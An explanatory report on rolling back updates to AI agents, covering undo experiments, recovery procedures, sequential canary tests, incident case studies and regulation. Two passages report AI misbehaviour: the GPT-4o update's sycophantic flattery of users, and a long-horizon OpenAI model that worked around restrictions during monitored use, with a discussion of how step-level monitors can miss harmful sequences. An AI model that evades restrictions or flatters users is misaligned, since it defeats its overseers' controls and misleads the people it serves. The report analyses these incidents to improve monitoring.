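| What Wang and Qi measured | Tasks | Result | Same measure with no change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome after restoring the stored prompt | 20 | 95% | 95% |
| Same outcome after a regenerated undo (three undos) | 30 | 75%, 83%, 90% | 98% |
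| Different outcome while a change was live (three changes) | 50 | 24%, 28%, 24% | 8% |

The stored prompt restored the agent's behaviour to within normal variation. An identical prompt should do this, so the result mainly confirms that the measurement works. For the regenerated undos, Wang and Qi hid the old prompt and asked the optimiser to write one that would restore the earlier behaviour. The three results fell 16 points short of normal agreement on average, with a 95% interval from 7 to 27. The undos were close variants of one another, and the gate refused all three, so a platform without a stored copy could not have reversed the change.

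The live changes altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation (interval 8% to 27%). Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. The average success rate barely moved, so a monitor of the failure rate would have shown almost no change while many customers got different results. Restoring the old prompt changes only future outcomes. The share of altered outcomes would probably be smaller for the support agent, because the agent in the experiment solved only about half of its tasks and had more outcomes that could go either way.

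### Requiring a working undo before adoption

Storing a copy of a prompt is simple, but it is harder to store a copy of a system whose changes affect files, tools and settings at once. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a working undo before a change is adopted. For example, to reverse a change that sets a timeout to 60 seconds, the system needs a record of whether a timeout existed before and what it was. The undo then restores the earlier value, such as 30 seconds, or deletes the setting if there was none.

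In EvoUndo, each proposed change comes with an undo program, a list of everything the change affects, and a step that records earlier values. EvoUndo applies and reverses the change in many simulated states of the system, because an undo that works in one state may fail in another. In the main experiment, the undo had to work in all ten development states, then in at least 19 of 20 similar hidden states and at least 19 of 20 structurally different ones. EvoUndo also observes the change's effects itself. In a separate check, Sah and colleagues left an effect off the list in 300 changes, and EvoUndo detected every omission.

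The language model gpt-oss-120b was asked for one change on each of 600 tasks. Of these changes, 478 achieved their purpose, but 197 of those (41%) failed the recovery test. A gate that tested only for improvement would have approved those 197. The model then had up to four attempts to repair each undo, without altering the change. The table shows how many of the 197 undos it repaired.

| Feedback to the model | Basic undo operations | Extended undo operations |
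|---|---|---|
| Type of fault only | 0 | 180 |
| Exact location and details of the fault | 38 | 167 |

The basic operations could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing. The extended set could also restore files, network connections and the order of processing steps. A fixed program with full access to the earlier state could reverse 48 of the 197 changes with the basic operations and 191 with the extended set. Better feedback alone would therefore not have helped the model reverse most of the changes with the basic operations, because it lacked the operations it needed. Detailed feedback slightly reduced success with the extended set, but this effect did not recur with a second model.

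Sah and colleagues also compared EvoUndo with ordinary snapshots in 300 cases that required reversing one change while keeping a later one. Restoring a full snapshot always failed because it erased the later change too. Restoring only the parts affected by the first change worked in all 300 cases when the later change was elsewhere, and in 159 when both changes had altered the same part. EvoUndo succeeded in 243 and 131, respectively, and never where this selective restoration failed. A team that can copy the affected parts should therefore do so, and use generated undo programs only when copying is impossible. All of these tests used a simulated system, without outside services or irreversible actions.

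### The recovery procedure

Before releasing an update, the team stores what it will need for a rollback. Lonkar's list includes the earlier configuration, tool and interface versions, routing, feature switches and any steps needed to convert stored memories. For the support agent, the team could store the following.

| Part | What to store | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, or the exact version of a hosted model | A newer model interprets the old instructions differently |
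| Prompts and skills | The full text | Someone has to reconstruct it |
| Memory | A snapshot, plus a log of which version wrote each later entry | The team can't separate good entries from bad ones |
| Tools | The version of each tool and its interface | Old instructions call functions that no longer exist |
| Routing and settings | Traffic shares, switches and handover thresholds | Some customers still reach the withdrawn version |

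The team then rehearses the rollback. Lonkar asks for a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction to put the old prompt back. The rehearsal should start from a copy of the system that has run the new version for several days, because memories and settings will have changed by the time the team needs to roll back. The team should also time the restoration. If a provider plans to retire the hosted model that the old version uses, the team has to find and test a replacement before the old version stops working.

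To withdraw a change, the engineer freezes other releases, stops sending new tickets to the withdrawn version and passes unfinished conversations to people. The engineer should restore all the stored parts together, since an old prompt with new tools is another untested combination. The engineer also clears any cached replies.

The team has to decide separately how to restore the agent's memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores whole snapshots of it, while Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine can restore individual entries. Restoring Monday's snapshot removes everything the faulty version wrote during the week, including correct changes of address. Restoring single entries keeps the addresses but may miss summaries that the agent wrote from faulty entries. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore argues that a rollback should also trace material derived from faulty entries, and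 that the team should then test whether those entries still influence the agent.

Next, the team checks that the old behaviour has returned. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files shows whether the right versions are in place, but not whether they work with the current memory and tools. To test that, the team can rerun probe tasks from before the release. If two runs of the old version agreed on 95 of 100 tasks at that time, and the restored version matches the earlier outcomes on only 79, the old behaviour has not fully returned. Checking with live scores takes longer. If the restored version fails 5% of tasks, a bet against a failure rate of 8% or more needs about 430 scores on average to reach wealth of 20, and the reviewer would take about 21 working days to provide them.

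The engineer also has to deal with actions that took effect outside the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. Some of these mechanisms restore a stored fact and others reverse a half-finished task. Fewer reverse completed external actions, such as payments. The agent must record the details needed to reverse an action when it acts. If the log holds the transaction number of every refund, the team can list the refunds made by the withdrawn version, check them and correct the wrong ones. A person should approve each correction, because taking back a refund that a customer was owed would do further harm.

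The final step is to complete the record. Lonkar's record of a limited release includes fingerprints of both versions, start and end times, the amount of traffic exposed, the measurements, the alarms, the reason for the rollback and any compensating actions. The survey of self-evolving agents adds the derived objects the team checked, the places it couldn't inspect and the traces that remain. The support team should also note which later updates lost their approval, so that nobody reinstates one based on an old certificate.

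### What a rollback cannot restore

A customer who has read a wrong answer may already have acted on it. The team can send a correction, but it can't undo a missed flight or recover private data that the agent sent to a stranger. Data written to another company's system may have spread further before anyone deletes it. A customer may also have been short of money for a week before a payment was reversed.

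The withdrawn version can also influence other models. Suppose the company trained a smaller model on the support agent's replies, including 8,000 from the faulty version. Restoring the agent doesn't change the smaller model. To remove the influence reliably, the company has to return to weights from before that training and retrain without the faulty version's replies. The company therefore needs a stored copy of those weights and a label on every reply showing which version wrote it. Shared skills cause a similar problem. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* warns that a faulty procedure in a common library can make many agents fail in the same way, and each agent that copied it needs its own correction.

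Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before release and applying stricter controls to them. One option is a delay, such as holding each refund for 24 hours, but this helps only if someone notices the fault within that time. In the earlier example with 20 scored tickets a day, a version that failed 8% of tasks ran for about 19 days before the alarm. At 400 tickets a day, it would handle about 7,400 tickets before the alarm. If one ticket in ten led to a refund, that would be about 740 refunds, and the 24-hour hold would already have ended for nearly all of them. If that risk is unacceptable, a person has to approve each refund in advance, as with account deletions.

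## Practice in software, AI services and medical regulation

The support team gets 20 trusted scores a day and waits weeks for an alarm. A streaming service has far more data, because every device automatically reports whether a title started and how long that took. Netflix runs sequential tests on this data and can get an alarm within seconds.

### Canary tests at Netflix

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix gives a new version of its app to a small random group of users and compares them with a control group on the existing version. Netflix's earlier system, Kayenta, used tests designed to be run only once. Testing early could miss small faults, but waiting let large faults harm more users, so developers ran the tests repeatedly, which produced too many false alarms.

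One important measure is play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the title. An average can hide a fault here. If most plays become slightly faster and a few become extremely slow, the average may not change, but Netflix's engineers regard those few slow starts as a severe fault. The test therefore compares whole distributions. Let $F(x)$ be the share of plays that start within $x$ milliseconds. The new version is acceptable if

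$$F_{\text{new}}(x) \ge F_{\text{old}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If the condition holds, the new version's delays cause no more expected harm than the old one's. This assumes only that a longer delay is never less harmful than a shorter one, so developers don't have to agree on how bad a two-second delay is.

The test draws a band around each observed curve. With $n$ plays per version and a false-alarm limit of α, each band extends above and below its curve by

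$$\epsilon_n = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(en)+0.8\ln(3224/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, both bands contain the true curves at every sample size. The test can end in two ways:

- It raises an alarm when, at some $x$, the old version's curve is more than $2\epsilon_n$ above the new one's.
- It passes the release when, at every $x$, the old version's lead plus $2\epsilon_n$ is below a tolerance τ that the developer has chosen.

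With α = 1% and 10,000 plays per version, $2\epsilon_n$ is 6.0 percentage points. A similar test planned for a single look would need a gap of only 3.5 points. The second rule ensures that the test ends, by about 58,000 plays per version if the tolerance is 5 points.

The two rules overlap. A true gap of 1 point will usually pass, but a gap of 4 points will usually raise an alarm before it can pass, despite being within the tolerance. The dividing line is at about half the tolerance, so a developer who wants to accept losses of up to 5 points should set τ at 10. Lindon and colleagues also worry that small losses may add up over many releases. The canary test can't prevent this form of bio-creep, because its control group always runs the previous version.

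In one test, the p-value for play delay fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. The new version had increased the median delay by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, so the test showed that the release was slower well before it could measure the slowdown precisely. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything. The test compared the waiting times between successful starts in the two groups and raised an alarm after 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. These two successes don't show how often the test misses faults.

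In these tests, an alarm went to the developers, who decided for themselves what to do next. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes the usual response in streaming companies. If the new version produces more errors, for example, the company halts the release and returns to the previous version. A rollback at this stage is easy because few users have the new version.

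The test of waiting times assumes that their distribution doesn't change during the test. This is reasonable over a few seconds, but a test on a rarely used device may run long enough for viewing habits to change with the time of day. Lindon and colleagues suggest instead comparing each version's share of the events, which remains valid when the overall rate changes.

The support team could not simply copy this method. If the reviewer divided 20 daily scores equally between two versions, collecting 1,000 for each would take 100 working days, and even then the test would raise an alarm only if the gap was about 19 points or more. Netflix is fast mainly because it measures a large number of plays automatically.

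### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its term for this eagerness to please, and decided to trust the positive results.

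The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, a quick partial measure like those in the support team's graded plan. On Monday, three days after the release was complete, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

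OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the combined effect, for the same reason that the support team could miss a conflict between two harmless instructions.

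OpenAI did not report running a sequential monitor, so what one would have needed here is a matter of analysis. A monitor that used thumbs-up ratings might have produced growing evidence in favour of the update. To detect the harm, OpenAI would have needed a score for sycophancy, defined before release, and an evaluator that did not itself prefer flattering replies. Nobody had been scoring releases for sycophancy, and no choice of test could have made up for that. With such a score, OpenAI would have had enough conversations to detect the problem. If the limit were 5% and the new version flattered inappropriately in 10% of replies, the bet tuned to 8% in an earlier section would raise an alarm after about 170 scored replies. A holdback on the previous version would have shown whether the update was the cause.

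OpenAI now says that it will block a release over behaviour problems even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run a trial phase for volunteers. An expert's veto has no known false-alarm rate, but it can cover harms that nobody has learned to measure. A team can record each veto and the later test results to learn how reliable its experts are.

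### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some replies worse, and none involved new model weights (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

| Fault | Start | Known extent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from September 4 |
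| A wrong setting inserted out-of-place characters and obvious code errors | August 25 | Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| New code for choosing words triggered a compiler fault | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small canary groups. These checks missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

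The three faults were hard to find because each affected different models and platforms at different rates. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Fixes for all three faults were in place by September 12, according to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

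The third fault began in August, when Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround added in December 2024 for a related problem. They believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. Removing it was an update like any other and needed its own test.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the first fault would have been hard to detect in an overall average. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted replies were, so suppose 5% of normal replies and 35% of misrouted ones failed. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise from 5% to 5.24%. Even with the best bet, a monitor with a 5% limit would need about 50,000 scored replies to reach a wealth of 20. With 16% of requests misrouted, as at the peak, it would need about 160.

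If the monitor kept a separate score for each type of server, it would need only around 10 scored replies from the affected servers to raise an alarm. With 50 groups of servers and the stricter alarm level given earlier for 50 monitors, it would need about 20. This works only if someone has thought to group replies by server. A holdback on an older model version might not have helped, because the same routing error could have affected both versions.

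The second fault had a more obvious measure, since a program can count Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions without human labels. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. It also planned more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its live systems. A sequential monitor could use scores from those tests, provided that they detect the kinds of damage users notice.

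### A prompt line that passed the first tests

Anthropic had similar trouble in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about quality to three changes. One was an instruction to keep replies short, added to the prompt on April 16 after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed. One test showed that the instruction reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

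Here a suitable test was available within days of the release, but Anthropic had not included it in its approval tests. A harm monitor on that measure might have helped, but a small test set could easily have missed the difference. Ruling out a 3-point loss takes about 1,200 tasks per version, by the same calculation as for the support team's margins. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make the agent less capable.

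In another of the three changes, on March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Its tests had correctly predicted slightly lower performance and much shorter waits, but users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. More data could not have corrected the mistake, which was in the margin. Anthropic had accepted a loss of performance that was too large for many of its customers.

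### A pause for a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a withdrawal before public release. OpenAI had given some of its staff limited access to a model that could work on one problem for hours or days. OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted how the model would behave over such long periods. In monitored use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to reach its goal, and OpenAI paused access. The company does not say when it paused access or how long this was after the first incident.

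OpenAI used the incidents to build new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that judges each session as a whole. The monitor can pause the work and ask the user whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

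A rate-based test is poorly suited to the original decision to pause, because one deliberate evasion of a security restriction was reason enough under a hard limit like the one described earlier. A sequential monitor would be more useful after access was restored, but it would have to score whole sessions. In some incidents each step looked acceptable and only the sequence was harmful, so a monitor that scored single actions would have passed every step.

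OpenAI does not say how many sessions have run since then. If there were 300 with no serious evasion, the 95% upper limit on the rate would still be about 1% of sessions. The replays are also hard to interpret without numbers, because the model's behaviour varies between runs and some replays might have gone well even without the new safeguards. Running each situation many times with and without the safeguards would separate their effect from chance.

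OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment is an update, and its protected measure is the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards catch. If that share is near 90%, a 5-point margin again requires testing each version on about 450 unwanted actions. A small set of replayed incidents isn't enough, so the company has to create many more test cases or accept a wider margin.

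### What medical and European rules require

The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance on medical devices recommends that a plan for future changes contain a list of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The assessment should cover each change separately, its effect on the other changes, and the combined effect of all the changes. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that complies with the law.

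For each change, the protocol should set acceptance criteria in advance and name the statistical tests. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare the modified device with both the original and the last modified version. The support team needs the same two comparisons to detect a sudden loss and a slow decline. If a manufacturer plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks how it will keep developers from learning too much about the data.

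A change that fails its criteria must stay out of the device, and the protocol should include this rule. However, the manufacturer may retest the change if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. Each retest gives a useless change another chance to pass, so a well-designed protocol would count retests in its error budget.

The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes. It issued its current guidance in August 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan should describe what triggers monitoring, how often it happens and how the company would roll back a change. The guidance's sections on testing and updates don't set a statistical error rate, either for approving a bad change or for raising a false alarm. The manufacturer has to justify its own statistical plan to the FDA.

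The EU AI Act has related rules for high-risk AI systems, which are legally binding once the high-risk provisions apply. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. If a provider has reason to believe that a system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, as appropriate.

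Article 9 of the Act also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. None of these articles sets an acceptable rate of false alarms or missed harms. A provider could therefore meet the monitoring duty with a sequential test, but the four articles don't require one. An auditor of such a plan has to ask for the error rates and the smallest detectable harm, because the rules don't guarantee that the plan states either.

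### The case for stated error rates

In medicine, monitoring plans of any kind appear to be rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. That review studied gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans they did not report.

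Dolin and colleagues argue that clinicians check deployed models too irregularly, often after patients have been harmed, and that average results can hide harm to particular groups. They want each check to be a hypothesis test with stated error rates and a margin chosen for its clinical importance. Their framework first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than the margin, and then looks for the patients most affected.

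This order suits a fixed model whose patients change, but it could miss harm caused by an update. If the new model makes more mistakes while the patients and their illnesses stay the same, the test for changed data would detect no change and the performance test would never start. A team that monitors updates should therefore test performance directly. Dolin and colleagues' performance test does this, and it uses the same hypothesis as the support team's harm monitor, that any loss is within the margin.

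The tests in Dolin and colleagues' summary table, such as the t-test and the Mann–Whitney test, are ordinarily valid for only one planned look at the data. Kayenta also used the Mann–Whitney test, and Netflix's developers undermined its guarantee by repeating it. Dolin and colleagues recommend sequential looks to reduce the number of labels needed, so a hospital that follows their advice needs versions of these tests designed for repeated use. The researchers also assume that cases within each period are independent, and they leave out generative models, such as the language model that runs the support agent.

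They considered three alternatives. Models that learn continuously need frequent labels and are hard to audit. Bayesian change detection needs prior distributions that hospitals rarely have. Conformal tests assume that data are exchangeable, which can easily fail to hold when patients, sites and treatments are related. Han and Qu's forecasting experiments showed that this assumption can fail badly.

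### Cost, scarce labels and alarm fatigue

Scoring the tasks for a sequential test can be expensive, although the calculations cost almost nothing. Suppose the support team's reviewer spends five minutes on each ticket and costs $40 an hour. Scoring 20 tickets a day then costs about $67, or $16,700 in a year of 250 working days. An update that fails 8% of tasks instead of 5% causes 12 extra failures a day, which cost $120 at $10 each. If nobody would otherwise notice for 180 days, an alarm after 19 days saves about $19,300. Catching one such update a year would pay for the monitor. A team whose failures cost less, or whose customers complain at once, might reasonably spend less.

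Some services can't get enough labels at any reasonable price. The support team's monitor needs 370 labels to detect a failure rate of 8% against a limit of 5%, and a hospital that confirms 50 diagnoses a month would take more than seven months to collect that many. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the most informative cases, or using substitute labels such as billing codes and laboratory results. They acknowledge that substitutes may be inaccurate and become less reliable over time. The hospital should also state the smallest harm its monitor could detect within a year.

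A team can use complaints to monitor an update if it randomly assigns users to the old or new version. If the groups are the same size and the update causes no extra complaints, each new complaint is equally likely to come from either group, so the team can bet on which one as it would on a fair coin. If complaints are twice as common under the new version, the team's wealth reaches 20 after about 53 complaints on average. The total number of complaints may rise after a news story without invalidating the test. The team should count each user only once, and it still has to check that the new version hasn't just made complaining easier.

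Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. Lindon and colleagues saw a related problem at Netflix, where repeatedly using tests designed for a single look at the data could erode developers' trust and lead them to look for faults that did not exist. A time-uniform limit on false alarms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A company that tests 100 releases a day on ten measures each, with a 1% limit per measure, could still average up to ten false alarms a day.

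As with the fifty monitors, a stricter limit requires little extra data. Under Netflix's formula, reducing the false-alarm limit from 1% to 0.01% widens the bands by about 14% at 10,000 plays per version. Detecting the same gap then takes about 30% more plays, and the company's expected number of false alarms falls to at most one every ten days. A stricter limit doesn't help with true alarms about trivial losses, which call for a wider margin or a response that matches the size of the loss, such as a message the developer can read the next morning.
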